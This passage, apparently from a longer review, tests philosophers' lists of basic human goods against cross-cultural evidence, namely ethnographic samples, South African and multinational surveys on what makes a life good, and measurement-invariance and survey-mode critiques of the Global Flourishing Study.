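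The indexers' tags and the computer's word search did not always agree. The indexers had tagged 264 of the song passages as about warfare, slightly fewer than the 283 expected by chance, whereas the computer found words related to war in 3,154 passages, compared with 2,254 expected by chance. A word search can misclassify an ambiguous word, and an indexer can miss a passage or apply one tag to several pages. Researchers can search millions of words by computer, but they need to use a second method as well.

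The same comparison gives some indirect evidence about play and the treatment of the dead. Tags for games or childhood activities appeared on 377 song passages, against 277 expected, and tags for funerals or mourning appeared on 924, against 517 expected. People often sing, then, when they play and when they bury someone. To test Finnis's claim directly, researchers would have to count the societies in which people play, as Mehr and colleagues did for music, and find out whether those people value play. I would be surprised if anyone found a society without play, but its association with song doesn't show that every society has it.

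### Friendship

The anthropologist Daniel Hruschka looked for friendship in the 60 societies of the Probability Sample File for his book *Friendship* (2010). *That's What Friends are For* (Gray and Escasa, 2011), a review of the book, explains that he began with a Western idea of friendship and checked which parts of it appeared elsewhere. *Friendship and partner choice in rural Colombia* (Redhead, Dalla Ragione and Ross, 2023) reports that he found mutual aid, gifts and affection across the sample, while informality, confiding and frequent socialising appeared only sporadically. People don't always choose their friends. In some places parents arrange their children's friendships or pass their own on to them. Lunda farmers in Zambia seal friendships with a rite of blood brotherhood.

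The claim that features of friendship recur across societies is weaker than Finnis's claim about all societies, which only a society-by-society count could justify. But the features that recur are the ones his account requires, because people can act for a friend's sake without having chosen each other or sharing secrets. Aristotle's account in the previous section fits less well, since Aristotle expects friends to spend their time together.

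Hruschka looked for relationships that resemble Western friendship, so those he found were bound to resemble it somewhat, and the recurrence of affection and help is partly a product of the search. The same bias should have led him to plenty of confiding, but he didn't find much, which makes that result more informative. Even so, the ethnographers may have missed some. Gray and Escasa report Hruschka's complaint that anthropologists have long been obsessed with kinship and have largely ignored friendship. He also warns that such surveys often rely on what people say friends should do, not on counts of what they do.

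Fowers (2025) concludes more radically from this literature that understandings of friendship in other times and cultures differ from the Western psychological view in virtually every respect. In some of them, he writes, friendship is involuntary, public and non-intimate. His conclusion seems too strong if friends in so many societies are fond of each other and help each other. Unequal friendships are a harder case, because they are sometimes difficult to tell from patronage (Beer, 2001, *Friendship, Anthropology of*). If a landowner feeds a poor man's family in bad years, and the poor man supports him in every quarrel, a coder has to decide whether the two are friends, and the ethnography may give little help.

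It is also hard to tell whether people value these friendships for their own sake. Hruschka told ASU News, in *Anthropologist examines friendship across cultures* (2011), that how friends provide help defines friendship in diverse settings. But close friends generally avoid keeping accounts, which suggests that friendship is more than a way of getting help. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Douglas Kenrick gives Hruschka's example of the Maasai, among whom a friend in an *osotua* relationship gives because the other is in need, and it is crude even to mention repayment. We would expect people to treat someone they care about this way, but a good insurance scheme also works this way, and Kenrick reports a colleague's remark that pooling risk is part of the function of friendship.

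Redhead and colleagues asked 470 people in four rural Colombian communities about their friends and about who helped whom. In the poorer communities, friends and supporters were more often the same people. In the less poor communities, the two groups overlapped somewhat less, but people still had friends. This is slight evidence that people want friends for something besides help. It would be stronger if the researchers had followed the same people as they became richer, because the four communities also differ in other ways.

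### Religion among hunter-gatherers

Hunter-gatherers are an important test for religion, because the large organised religions emerged after agriculture began. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* (Peoples, Duda and Marlowe, 2016) codes 33 hunter-gatherer societies for animism, belief in an afterlife, shamanism, ancestor worship and belief in a single creator god, and for whether the ancestors or the god take an active part in human affairs. It defines animism as the belief that natural things such as plants, animals and thunder have intentions or a vital force and can influence people's lives. It concludes that animism is the oldest of these traits, and that the common ancestors of present-day hunter-gatherers already had it.

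They also write that belief in supernatural agents occurs in virtually all human cultures, citing, among others, Donald Brown's *Human Universals* (1991), a well-known catalogue of traits that anthropologists have found everywhere. But they add that many hunter-gatherer societies have little or no concept of religion as such. Healing dances and rites are part of ordinary life, and the gods usually take no interest in how people treat each other. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the idea of sinning against the gods is vague, and people deal with wrongdoing themselves.

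Whether animism fits Finnis's account depends on whether we use the description in his survey or the one in his list. The survey requires only powers that people respect as suprahuman, and a spirit in the thunder might qualify. The good on his list is a concern with the origin and order of the universe and one's place in it. A man who avoids a certain waterfall because he thinks its spirit is bad-tempered may have no such concern. A coder who marks animism as present in a society has therefore not established whether its members have that concern. Whether religion belongs on a list at all is a separate question.

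### Galton's problem

Suppose all 60 societies in a sample have music. This would be weaker evidence that music is a basic human good if they had all learned it from one neighbour or inherited it from one ancestral people. This is called Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s in response to a comparative study by the anthropologist Edward Tylor.

We can put a rough number on it. If societies resemble one another, with an average correlation of r between pairs, then the average over n of them has a variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be if they were independent. They therefore carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent societies:

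effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the average correlation r between societies is 0.1, 60 societies are equivalent to 60 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) = 60 / 6.9, or about 9 independent ones. Adding more societies hardly helps. At the same correlation, 315 societies are equivalent to 9.7 independent ones, and the number can't exceed 1/r, or 10, however large the sample. Reducing the correlation helps much more, since at r = 0.01 the original 60 are equivalent to about 38.

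How confidently we can rule out exceptions depends on how many of the 60 societies are independent. If one society in twenty lacked music, the chance that 60 independent societies would all have it is only about 5 per cent (0.95 to the power of 60). With nine independent societies, the chance is still about 5 per cent when 28 per cent of societies lack music (0.72 to the power of 9). So finding music in all 60 might rule out all but rare exceptions, or it might be consistent with a quarter of the world's societies lacking it.

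The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a real one is difficult to get for a universal trait. If every society in the sample has music, we can't use the sample to estimate how strongly having music is correlated between neighbouring societies, because the trait doesn't vary. We have to borrow an estimate from traits that do.

Choosing societies that have had little to do with one another can reduce the problem, so the Probability Sample File takes only one from each cluster. Murdock and White also recorded each society's language family, economy, political organisation and rule of descent, and used them to estimate how much of the similarity between cultures comes from shared history. Peoples and colleagues instead built a family tree of their 33 societies from 301 published genetic and linguistic trees, and worked out where on it each trait probably arose. If two sister peoples both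 inherited animism, the tree shows one origin, not two. This method handles inheritance better than borrowing, and people do borrow religious beliefs from their neighbours.

Shared ancestry gives defenders of lists some support as well as a problem. Perhaps all peoples sing because their common ancestors sang before they left Africa, more than 60,000 years ago. If so, their descendants have changed their languages, food and gods, but none of the 315 peoples in the database has given up music. They may have kept singing because it is good for them, or only because it comes easily and requires little of them.

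### War, hierarchy and the ethnographer's categories

War and hierarchy are very widespread too, and Brown's catalogue includes conflict and inequalities of prestige, but nobody proposes to put these on a list of basic goods. Finnis can dismiss them easily because he never argued from universality. He says that however common or natural the urge to cruelty is, it needs a special explanation, such as a distorted wish for freedom or self-assertion, in a way that curiosity and friendliness do not. *Justification in Finnis' Natural Law Theory* objects that this helps only if we can tell the desires that reveal goods from those that don't, and that calling the difference self-evident doesn't give us a way to do so.

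Someone who wants to use the ethnographic record as evidence could look at what people feel a need to justify. If Finnis is right, every society demands a reason for killing. People may have to justify a particular friend, but they seldom have to explain why they want friends at all. This test would separate war from friendship without relying on the philosopher's own judgement of either. It would work less well for hierarchy, because many people take it for granted, including some at the bottom.

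Ethnographers may still be creating the agreement across cultures themselves, by describing what they see in the terms they brought with them. Finnis reports a survey by Thomas Davitt of scholars who had tried to list the basic human drives. Their lists ranged from one drive to twelve. Since they were all describing human beings, much of the difference must come from how they divided the subject.

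Recordings are a partial check on ethnographers' summaries, because we can listen to them ourselves. Mehr and colleagues played 118 songs from 86 societies to 29,357 visitors to a website, and asked them to guess whether each was a dance song, a lullaby, a healing song or a love song. The listeners were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. They did best with dance songs, at 54 per cent, and barely beat chance with love songs, at 26 per cent. So some of the categories correspond to something outsiders can hear, although "love song" may be mainly the collector's label.

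*Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* similarly compares everyday interactions in several cultures. People asked one another for an object or help once every few minutes, and the others complied about seven times as often as they refused. When they refused, they tended to give a reason. Generosity varies a great deal between cultures in experiments with larger sums and anonymous partners, but these small favours among people who knew each other varied much less. This is good evidence for Finnis's claim that every society favours co-operation, at least on a small scale, but it tells us less about why people value co-operation. A recording can show a woman fetching water for her neighbour, but researchers would have to ask her whether she would miss the neighbour's company if the village had taps.

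## Asking people in different societies what makes a life good

A researcher who asks people what makes a life good has to decide whether to suggest any answers. If she asks an open question, people can name goods she never thought of, but they may forget to mention what they take for granted. If she reads out a fixed list, she can compare countries item by item, but nobody can choose a good she left off, and people may accept some items just because they sound worthwhile.

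Clark and Qizilbash (2007), in *Core Poverty, Vagueness and Adaptation*, report a survey in which the same people answered both open questions and questions about a preset list. In 2001, interviewers asked 941 adults in three South African communities to name the most basic aspects of life, meaning those a person cannot cope without. Housing came first, followed by food, water, work and money, and more than 42 per cent of people mentioned each of these. Clothing, education, health, electricity and safety came next. The interviewers then asked people to accept or reject each aspect on a list chosen in advance. About 95 per cent or more accepted freedom, self-respect and religion, none of which was among the ten most common open answers.

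The open answers were mostly about material things, and on their own they would understate how much else these people cared about. Several answers also matched goals of the government's Reconstruction and Development Programme, and Clark and Qizilbash suspect that politics influenced these answers. An earlier South African survey had asked what the government could do to help each household most. Clark and Qizilbash complain that such a question produces a wish list and misses needs that people have already met.

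The fixed list has the opposite fault, because people accept almost everything on it. They gave nearly all the items a similar weight, and if 90 per cent agreement were enough to call an item basic, virtually all of them would qualify. So when people accept religion after an interviewer mentions it, that is only weak evidence that they value it.

Whom researchers ask also matters. Psychologists often rely on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Many participants in studies of what happiness means have been college students, most of whom have not yet raised children, lost a job or looked after a dying parent.

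### What people say happiness is

Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016), in *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, asked an older and more varied group "What is happiness for you?" The 2,799 participants were aged 30 to 60 and lived in Argentina, Brazil, Croatia, Hungary, India, Italy, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, South Africa and the United States. Half were women, and half had been to college. All of them lived in towns or cities, and the researchers recruited them in public places and by word of mouth, so they don't represent their countries. The study included no East Asian country.

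The researchers divided each answer into separate ideas and kept up to six per person, which gave them 7,551 definitions. Two people in each country then sorted the definitions into categories. Some of the categories came from psychological theories, but the researchers added others, including inner harmony, because people kept giving answers that didn't fit the theories.

People most often answered by describing a state of mind, and inner harmony accounted for almost 30 per cent of these descriptions. The figures for each country add up to 770 people who mentioned inner harmony, or 28 per cent of the sample. About a third mentioned family, and 29 per cent other relationships. Only about 4 per cent mentioned autonomy, 3 per cent mastery, and 7 per cent religion or spirituality.

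But inner harmony is a broad heading that includes inner peace, balance, contentment and a general sense of mental and physical well-being. Among the Norwegians who mentioned harmony, 70 per cent mentioned balance and 8 per cent contentment. Among those who mentioned it in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, 8 per cent mentioned balance and 59 per cent contentment. Being content with what one has may be different from balancing one's wishes against one's achievements, so the agreement across countries comes partly from the breadth of the heading.

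The results for relationships show how little we can infer when people don't mention something. More than half of the Norwegians mentioned relationships outside the family, but only 6 per cent of the Argentines did. That doesn't mean Argentines don't care about their friends. Most of them (77 per cent) described a state of mind, and someone who says that happiness is peace of mind may get that peace from friends. Delle Fave and colleagues point out that "What is happiness?" and "What makes you happy?" are different questions, and that researchers often treat answers to the second as answers to the first. The word for happiness also varies between languages. In most of these countries, its dictionary definition includes luck, and in northern India the researchers used two words, one Urdu and one Hindi.

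The researchers had expected people in collectivist countries to talk more about relationships, but a country's individualism score did not predict whether people mentioned family or other relationships. Mexicans and northern Indians mentioned relationships outside the family less than most, and New Zealanders more than most. Unexpectedly, people in individualistic countries were slightly more likely to mention harmony. *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies*, a review of this research, concludes that cultures differ mainly in how much weight they give to individual and relational goods. That seems right, but the review also says that Western societies tend to stress autonomy and pleasure while many Asian, African and Latin American ones stress social connection. The answers from Norway, Mexico and northern India don't follow that pattern.

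### South African answers beside Nussbaum's list

*Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being* (Clark, 2005) draws on interviews that covered people's reasons in more depth. In 1998, interviewers spoke to 157 people in Wallacedene and Murraysburg, South Africa. Wallacedene was a new township near Cape Town where most residents were black African migrant workers and their families. Murraysburg was a remote, largely coloured village with high unemployment. The interviewers began with an open question about what makes a life good. Then they named things, such as education, and asked whether people valued them and why. Finally, they asked people to rate a long list of items as essential, valuable, unimportant or undesirable.

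Clark concludes that most people would probably endorse most of the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum advocate. The table compares Nussbaum's current list with the answers to this survey and to the 2001 survey, which also covered Murraysburg. "Accepted" means about 95 per cent or more of respondents in the 2001 survey accepted the item as basic.

| Nussbaum's capability | Closest South African answers |
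|---|---|
| Life | Survival accepted |
| Bodily health | Health, nutrition, clean water and housing accepted; housing, food and water were the most common open answers |
| Bodily integrity | Safety accepted, and fairly common among the open answers |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education accepted; people valued television and cinema for learning and daydreaming |
| Emotions | No close match, though people valued peace of mind |
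| Practical reason | Freedom accepted, but the word can mean many things |
| Affiliation | Self-worth and respect accepted; family and friends fell short of 95 per cent |
| Other species | No match |
| Play | People valued playing and watching sport |
| Control over one's environment | Jobs accepted; work and money were common open answers |

Most of Nussbaum's items have some counterpart, but matching headings are weak evidence of agreement. Housing matches bodily health only because she mentions shelter under that heading, and people who accept "freedom" may be thinking of the end of apartheid rather than critical reflection on a plan of life. Religion also passed the 95 per cent mark, which fits Finnis's list better than Nussbaum's because she includes only the freedom to practise it.

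Friendship is the one good that Finnis, Nussbaum and Fletcher all clearly include. The result for family and friends is weaker evidence against their lists than it seems, because the question was about bare essentials, and a person can cope without friends for longer than without water. In Khubus, an isolated village where interviewers spoke to 60 people, nobody or almost nobody rejected family and friends.

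Robeyns (2003), in a review of Clark's book *Visions Of Development*, makes a similar objection to the 1998 survey. The survey's open question asked people to think about the things that make a good life, including things they had, needed, wanted or desired. She argues that this wording invites people to name commodities, which explains why they talked about jobs, housing, education and income and said less about being healthy. I think she is right about that question, although her objection applies less to the reasons people gave when interviewers asked why they valued something.

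She also points out that Clark was criticising a 1995 version of Nussbaum's list, which Nussbaum had since revised substantially. He complained, for example, that it neglected recreation, which the current list covers under play.

The World Bank's *Voices of the Poor* project was much larger. For one of its volumes, published in 2000, Deepa Narayan and colleagues drew on discussions with about 20,000 poor people in 23 countries. They grouped what people said about a good life into material well-being (having enough), bodily well-being, social well-being, security, and freedom of choice and action. Clark thinks such studies broadly confirm his results, but he warns that power relations affect what people say in small groups. A young wife may not say in front of her mother-in-law that she most wants more influence at home.

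### Goods that the philosophers left out

Inner harmony isn't on any of the three lists, but that alone doesn't show that the lists are incomplete. Delle Fave and colleagues asked what happiness is, so people who answered "inner peace" may have been explaining what they mean by happiness, which Fletcher does list. A hedonist could say that peace of mind is a pleasant state. Nussbaum comes close to including it when she says that fear and anxiety should not stunt people's emotions. Clark's interviews are useful here because they were not mainly about happiness. The people interviewed valued a well-built house partly for the peace of mind it gave them, and television because it took their minds off their worries. This is some reason to list peace of mind separately, or at least to say explicitly that happiness includes it.

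Secure work fits more easily into the philosophers' lists. Nussbaum includes seeking work on equal terms with others, and Finnis's later list includes skilful performance in work. But an unemployed man in Murraysburg may want a regular wage more than equal treatment or a chance to show his skill. Because a wage is a means to other things, Nussbaum and Finnis can leave it off a list of basic goods while agreeing that he badly needs it. Security is harder to dismiss, because not having to worry about next month may be worth something even in months when nothing goes wrong.

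Social status is the most awkward omission from these lists. Many people told Clark's interviewers that they valued good clothes, a car or success at sport for the status these brought. Nussbaum and Fletcher list self-respect or its social bases, which everyone in a village can have at once. High status means ranking above other people, so a government could hardly promise it to all its citizens. It might still be good for the people who have it, in which case an account of well-being would have to include it even though a list of political entitlements would not.

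Some of the goods on philosophers' lists hardly appear in the answers. Few people in the study of 12 countries mentioned autonomy, and neither beauty nor virtue had its own category. Education had a category, but it is not among the ten that Delle Fave and colleagues report by country. Achievement was better represented, because the satisfaction category included reaching one's goals.

I wouldn't count this heavily against the lists. A question about happiness doesn't cover everything that is good for people, and someone may think that knowledge improves her life without thinking that it is part of being happy. Most of the participants also had full-time jobs, and they may have thought about autonomy only when they lost it. Still, a list's defenders can't explain every omission by saying that people take the good for granted. They need to show that people mention it when it is missing or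 would refuse to give it up.

### How much people want in a perfect world

People who agree on what is good may disagree about how much of it they want. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (2025), Krys, Kostoula and colleagues reanalyse two large studies that asked people in 61 countries about their ideal level of life satisfaction. They conclude that the societies where people want as much happiness as possible tend to be WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). A policy that treats maximum happiness as everyone's goal would therefore promote an ideal that many people don't share.

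The comparison doesn't show which feature of these societies matters, since Norway, for example, is Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic all at once. PsyPost's *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference* suggests following countries over time to see whether people value happiness more as their economies develop. If they do, the ideal would look less peculiar to the West.

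Krys and colleagues were testing an idea that Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) had already applied to more goods in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*. The idea, called the maximization principle, is that people would want the highest possible level of anything good if nothing stood in the way. In two studies, Hornsey and colleagues asked 2,392 and 6,239 people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence. People from holistic cultures, which emphasise contradiction, change and context, chose lower levels of all seven than other people.

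Comparing scores from different countries is a general problem for surveys, but Hornsey and colleagues have some evidence that people from holistic cultures don't simply avoid the top of any scale. When they asked about the ideal society instead of the ideal life, they found no differences between cultures. People who always avoided high numbers should have avoided them there too. According to Medical Xpress (2018), the researchers also doubt that collectivism explains the result, and Hornsey says that people have blended notions of perfection that "embrace both light and dark".

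None of this shows that happiness or health is good only in some cultures. A woman who would choose to live to 85 and one who would choose to live to 120 both want a long life. Neither Finnis nor Fletcher says how much of each good a person should have, and Nussbaum asks governments to guarantee only a threshold level of each.

The results do cause trouble for anyone who turns a list into a score. An index that adds a point for every increase in happiness assumes that more is always better. Someone who wants to be happy eight days out of ten, and is, would score lower than someone who is happy on all ten, even though she has the life she wants. A defender of the index could reply that she is mistaken and would be better off with ten, but that would need an argument about her, not only about what most Americans would choose.

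People's choices might also challenge the contents of a list. Some may choose less happiness because they think a life without any sorrow would be shallow. If so, they think sorrow itself contributes something to a good life, not merely that they could manage with less pleasure. Delle Fave and colleagues note that East Asians often associate happiness with a mixture of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and Fletcher's list has no obvious place for the unpleasant ones. But people who think extreme happiness makes one careless or doesn't last would also be expected to choose a moderate number, and they could accept his list as it stands. To tell these views apart, researchers would have to ask people why they chose the number they did.

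### Wanting something for what it brings

Asking people why they value a good is even more important for testing the claim that people everywhere value it for its own sake. That claim could be true even if societies ranked the good differently or disagreed about the ideal amount of it, but it would be false if the members of some society valued the good only as a means to something else.

Clark's interviews provide the best evidence on this point. People wanted clothes for protection from the weather, but also to look smart, attract the opposite sex or avoid shame. Most wanted a car mainly because it would take them further and faster. According to Robeyns's summary, people saw many basic necessities as means, which is how Finnis treats property. This supports leaving such things off a list of basic goods, although Clark thinks some of them may also be valuable in themselves.

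The reasons people gave are also better evidence of whether they value knowledge than the popularity of education is. A father who wants schooling for his daughter may be thinking only of her wages. But some people told the interviewers that they watched television because they were curious about the outside world and wanted to see other places. That is close to what Finnis means by valuing knowledge for its own sake, which for him can include learning from a television programme.

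Friendship came up as a reason for valuing other things. People liked sport, television and Coca-Cola partly because they could enjoy them with friends. This suggests that friendship is nearer to the end of the chain of reasons than those things are. But status came up in the same way, so a philosopher who relies on such chains will have to explain why friendship belongs on the list and status doesn't. The interviewers also didn't ask about friendship the way they asked about cars, so the interviews don't show whether people want friends for a further purpose.

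Delle Fave and colleagues put 27 per cent of the answers about relationships outside the family in a category for the intrinsic value of relationships, and 18 per cent in one for getting support, respect and recognition from others. But the researchers chose the "intrinsic value" label themselves, and the answers under it refer to having friends or other important people in one's life. People who say that happiness is having friends haven't said whether they value those friends for their own sake or for what they provide.

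## Checking that surveys measure the same thing in each country

Most international surveys ask for numbers to avoid interpreting free answers. A woman in Nairobi and a man in Osaka each rate how content they are with their friendships from 0 to 10, and researchers average the answers for each country. Comparing the averages is fair only if a 7 in Nairobi means the same as a 7 in Osaka. Two people with equally good friendships may give different numbers because one of them thinks it boastful to go above 8, or because the translator's word for "content" is stronger in one language.

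Psychologists usually describe how an answer relates to the thing it measures with an equation:

answer = intercept + loading × true level + error

The true level is how content the person really is, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept is the answer we would expect from someone whose true level is zero. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the true level rises by one. The error covers accidents such as a bad mood or a misheard question. The errors mostly cancel out across thousands of people, but the effects of a country's intercept and loading don't, so surveying more people doesn't remove them.

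Suppose the true means are 6.0 in country A and 6.4 in country B. Both loadings are 1, but the intercept is 1 in A and 0 in B. The observed means are then 1 + 6.0 = 7.0 in A and 0 + 6.4 = 6.4 in B, so A scores higher even though people in B are better off.

A one-point shift in all of A's answers doesn't change the differences between groups within A. If married people in A have a true mean of 6.2 and single people 5.8, their answers average 7.2 and 6.8, and the gap is still 0.4. But if A's loading were 0.5, the gap in their answers would shrink to 0.2, and a researcher might conclude that marriage matters less in A than it does.

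Measurement invariance means that a survey question relates to what it measures in the same way in every group compared. It has three levels, each including the one before.

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What we may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together | The broad pattern of answers, but no numbers |
| Metric | The pattern and the loadings | Gaps and associations, such as whether unemployment goes with a bigger drop in A than in B |
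| Scalar | The pattern, the loadings and the intercepts | Country averages |

To test for these levels, researchers fit the equation to all the countries at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between countries, then force the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts as well. If the fit gets much worse at one of these steps, the survey doesn't meet that level.

The test can't detect a bias that raises or lowers every answer by the same amount. An observed mean of 7.0 could come from an intercept of 1 and a true mean of 6.0, or from an intercept of 0 and a true mean of 7.0. With several questions about the same thing, researchers can notice if one runs high compared with the others. But if people in one country add a point to every answer, the model overestimates their true level, and researchers can correct the error only with evidence from outside the questionnaire.

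### The Global Flourishing Study

Researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities lead the Global Flourishing Study, which follows over 200,000 people in 22 countries and Hong Kong with a yearly questionnaire. The study is an obvious place to apply these distinctions because it covers many non-Western countries and its domains also underlie benchmarks for AI assistants. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first wave, which covered 202,898 people before mainland China joined. It defines flourishing as the extent to which all parts of a person's life are good, including their surroundings, such as their communities.

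Their main index has two questions for each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. For character, people say whether they always act to promote good, and whether they can always give up some happiness now for more later. The index only partly overlaps with the philosophers' lists. Relationships and character resemble Fletcher's friendship and virtue, and health is part of what Finnis calls life, but the index has no domain for knowledge, play or directing one's own life. The relationship questions ask whether people are content with their friendships, so someone who is content with having no friends could score 10.

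The wider survey has 109 items and took eight phases to develop. *Survey sampling design in wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2025) describes how a second translator reviewed each translation, a third person settled disagreements, and local partners tested the result on at least ten people in each of 36 languages. More than 150 scholars commented on the questionnaire, and the team revised it in response. But the team chose the core well-being questions in the first phase, before asking for comments, and the twelve questions of the index have the same wording as in a survey from 2017 and 2018. The consultation therefore seems to have changed the rest of the survey more than the index.

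VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues write in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (2026) that the vast majority of the study's core researchers work at Western institutions and that most of them trained at one. They add that the questions are "undoubtedly still shaped by Western perspectives".

On the twelve-question index, Indonesia has the highest mean, 8.10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89. The 2025 article warns against reading these figures as rankings, because translation, interview method and people's use of the scale could all affect them. In terms of the equation, countries can be ranked by their means only if their intercepts are equal.

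The team puts more weight on comparisons within each country. Married people score 7.34 and single people 6.92 on average across the 22 places in the first wave, but married people score 0.39 lower than single people in India and 0.35 lower in Tanzania. People with more education usually score higher, but they score lower in Australia and Hong Kong. People with jobs score 1.50 higher than unemployed people in the United States, but only 0.09 higher in Kenya.

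These results are descriptive, so they don't show that marriage makes Indians worse off. Married people tend to be older, for instance, and in Tanzania scores mostly fall with age. Finnis wouldn't have to remove marriage from his list either, since he could say it is a good that the index doesn't cover. But the results are evidence against assuming that a pattern found in Europe and North America holds everywhere. The contrast between Kenya and the United States needs more care because it compares the sizes of two gaps, which depends on equal loadings.

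### Whether the twelve questions hang together the same way

*Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019) tests all three levels with the survey of 2017 and 2018, which put the twelve questions to about 4,100 customers of a financial institution in the United States and about 4,800 clothing workers in Sri Lanka, Cambodia, China and Mexico. The paper measures fit mainly with the comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect and a fall of more than 0.01 between levels counts as a failure. The index was 0.975 at the configural level and 0.970 at the metric level, so both held. The scalar level failed because the index fell to 0.945.

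The researchers then let the intercepts for questions about meaning, character and health differ between countries, and the fit recovered to 0.964. This is known as partial scalar invariance. They concluded that this result supports the index's universal character, but advised some caution about those three domains. They should probably have advised more, since those domains make up half of the index. Their samples also differed in more than nationality, because the Americans were bank, insurance or similar customers and everyone else worked in the clothing industry.

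Even within one country, the six domains aren't clearly separate. In half of the American sample, the questions about happiness and meaning fell into the same group no matter how many groups the researchers allowed. *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index*, based on an online survey of 1,217 adults, also supports the index's structure but finds that happiness, mental health and meaning cluster closely.

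In *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* (2025), Zambelli, Tse and colleagues built a network of the twelve questions using the whole first wave. They linked two questions if the answers remained correlated after allowing for the other ten. In the network for all countries together, 51 of the 66 possible pairs had a positive link. The strongest links were within domains, as the index's design would lead us to expect.

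A model that gave each country its own network of links between answers fitted better than one with a single shared network. The link between mental health and life satisfaction varied most. It was 0.18 in Poland and 0.03 in Nigeria, and there was no reliable link in Kenya or South Africa. The link between mental health and happiness ranged from none in Nigeria to 0.36 in Australia. Answers tend to go together in every country, but which ones are most closely linked varies by country. The analysis uses correlations, which contain no information about intercepts, so it cannot support a ranking of countries.

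Zambelli and colleagues mention culture, the age of populations and differences in how people understand the questions as possible explanations for the differences between networks. The way people took the survey may be another. Zambelli and colleagues report the average correlation between answers, and Padgett and colleagues report how many people answered by telephone. In Egypt, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, where more than 80 per cent of people answered by telephone, the average correlation lies between 0.22 and 0.27. In the seven places where everyone answered online, it lies between 0.33 and 0.67. Hong Kong has the highest figure, which might mean that flourishing is unusually unified there, or that many members of an online panel clicked the same number all the way down the page. The five telephone countries are also poorer than the online ones, so this comparison cannot isolate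 the effect of the telephone, but it makes it risky to attribute all the differences between networks to culture.

### Telephone and online answers

People may be franker about being miserable on a web page than when speaking to an interviewer. Researchers call the influence of the survey method a mode effect. Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui (2025) point out in *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates* that the Global Flourishing Study used both methods in 15 countries and only the web in the other seven. Telephone answers were higher on average. They identified 23 earlier papers that used the data without accounting for this, and argue that the differences substantially weaken comparisons between countries.

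Whether people answer by telephone or online matters a great deal for a ranking of countries. According to Padgett and colleagues, 98 per cent of Indians answered by telephone, while every American answered online. If answering by telephone raises scores by half a point, India's mean will be half a point too high compared with that of the United States, and careful translation won't remove the difference.

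Survey mode may also distort comparisons within a country if it affects some people's answers more than others'. *Not Flourishing*, another analysis of the same data, finds that young people are happier than other age groups in telephone interviews and less happy in online ones. Blanchflower and Bryson (2026), in *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode*, compared three international surveys in 23 countries and also found that young people's unhappiness is much clearer in online surveys. They acknowledge that people were not randomly assigned to a survey mode, so each mode may have reached different kinds of people.

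The economist David Blanchflower and others repeated the criticism in *A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study* (2026). Blanchflower compared how people rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (their worst possible life) to 10 (their best) in the five of the eight countries surveyed both by telephone and online. The telephone average was 6.25 for people under 25, fell to 6.10 for those aged 35 to 44, and reached 7.05 for those aged 85 or more. The online average rose from 6.77 for the youngest group to 7.32 for those aged 75 to 84. Blanchflower attributes the difference to social desirability bias, which is people giving the answer they think will sound good.

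His figures don't isolate that bias. Telephone answers in his table are lower than online ones at almost every age, the opposite of what he and his colleagues found on average, probably because the two groups come from different countries. According to Padgett and colleagues' counts, about two-thirds of the telephone answers came from the Philippines and South Africa, and 86 per cent of the online answers came from Poland and Argentina. (Another of Blanchflower's tables appears to have the telephone and online columns swapped, so Padgett and colleagues' counts are better for checking this.) Comparing the two methods within each country would be fairer, and assigning people to a method at random would be best.

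In their 2026 reply, VanderWeele and colleagues agree that mode probably affects the results and say that the issue merits further attention. They say the effect is difficult to estimate because Gallup relied more on telephones in poorer countries with less reliable internet access, and because older people were much more likely to answer by telephone. They also point out that each person keeps the same method from year to year. This is a good defence of using the data to measure change within a person. If a person's intercept stays the same, subtracting last year's answer from this year's removes it and leaves the loading times the change in their true level, plus error. Keeping the same method doesn't help with comparing the level of flourishing in India with that in the United States.

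The exceptions that the team stresses may partly reflect how people were interviewed. India and Tanzania, where single people score higher than married people, are also the two countries with the largest shares of telephone interviews. If telephone interviews raise young people's scores, they will usually raise single people's scores too, because single people tend to be younger. Interview method is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 95 per cent of Egyptians also answered by telephone and Egypt is not one of the exceptions. Everyone in Australia and Hong Kong, where education has the reverse pattern, answered online, but so did everyone in five other countries where it doesn't. The exceptions may well be real, but researchers could easily check whether they remain when people of the same age are compared.

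### How many things the survey measures

Blanchflower also complains about the number of results. He counts 100 papers by overlapping groups of authors using the same data, and eight of the papers he examines draw on 68 variables. He suspects that many of these variables measure the same thing and that two might be enough. In the American data, for example, people's sense of belonging rises with age while anxiety falls, and most of the other variables follow one of these two patterns.

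If he were right, asking about six domains would amount to asking people whether they are happy. VanderWeele and colleagues reply that the domains often behave differently. People in richer countries rate their lives higher on the ladder question but report less meaning. People who suffered abuse as children report worse well-being as adults in most respects, yet they volunteer and give to charity more. In many countries life satisfaction rises with age but physical health doesn't.

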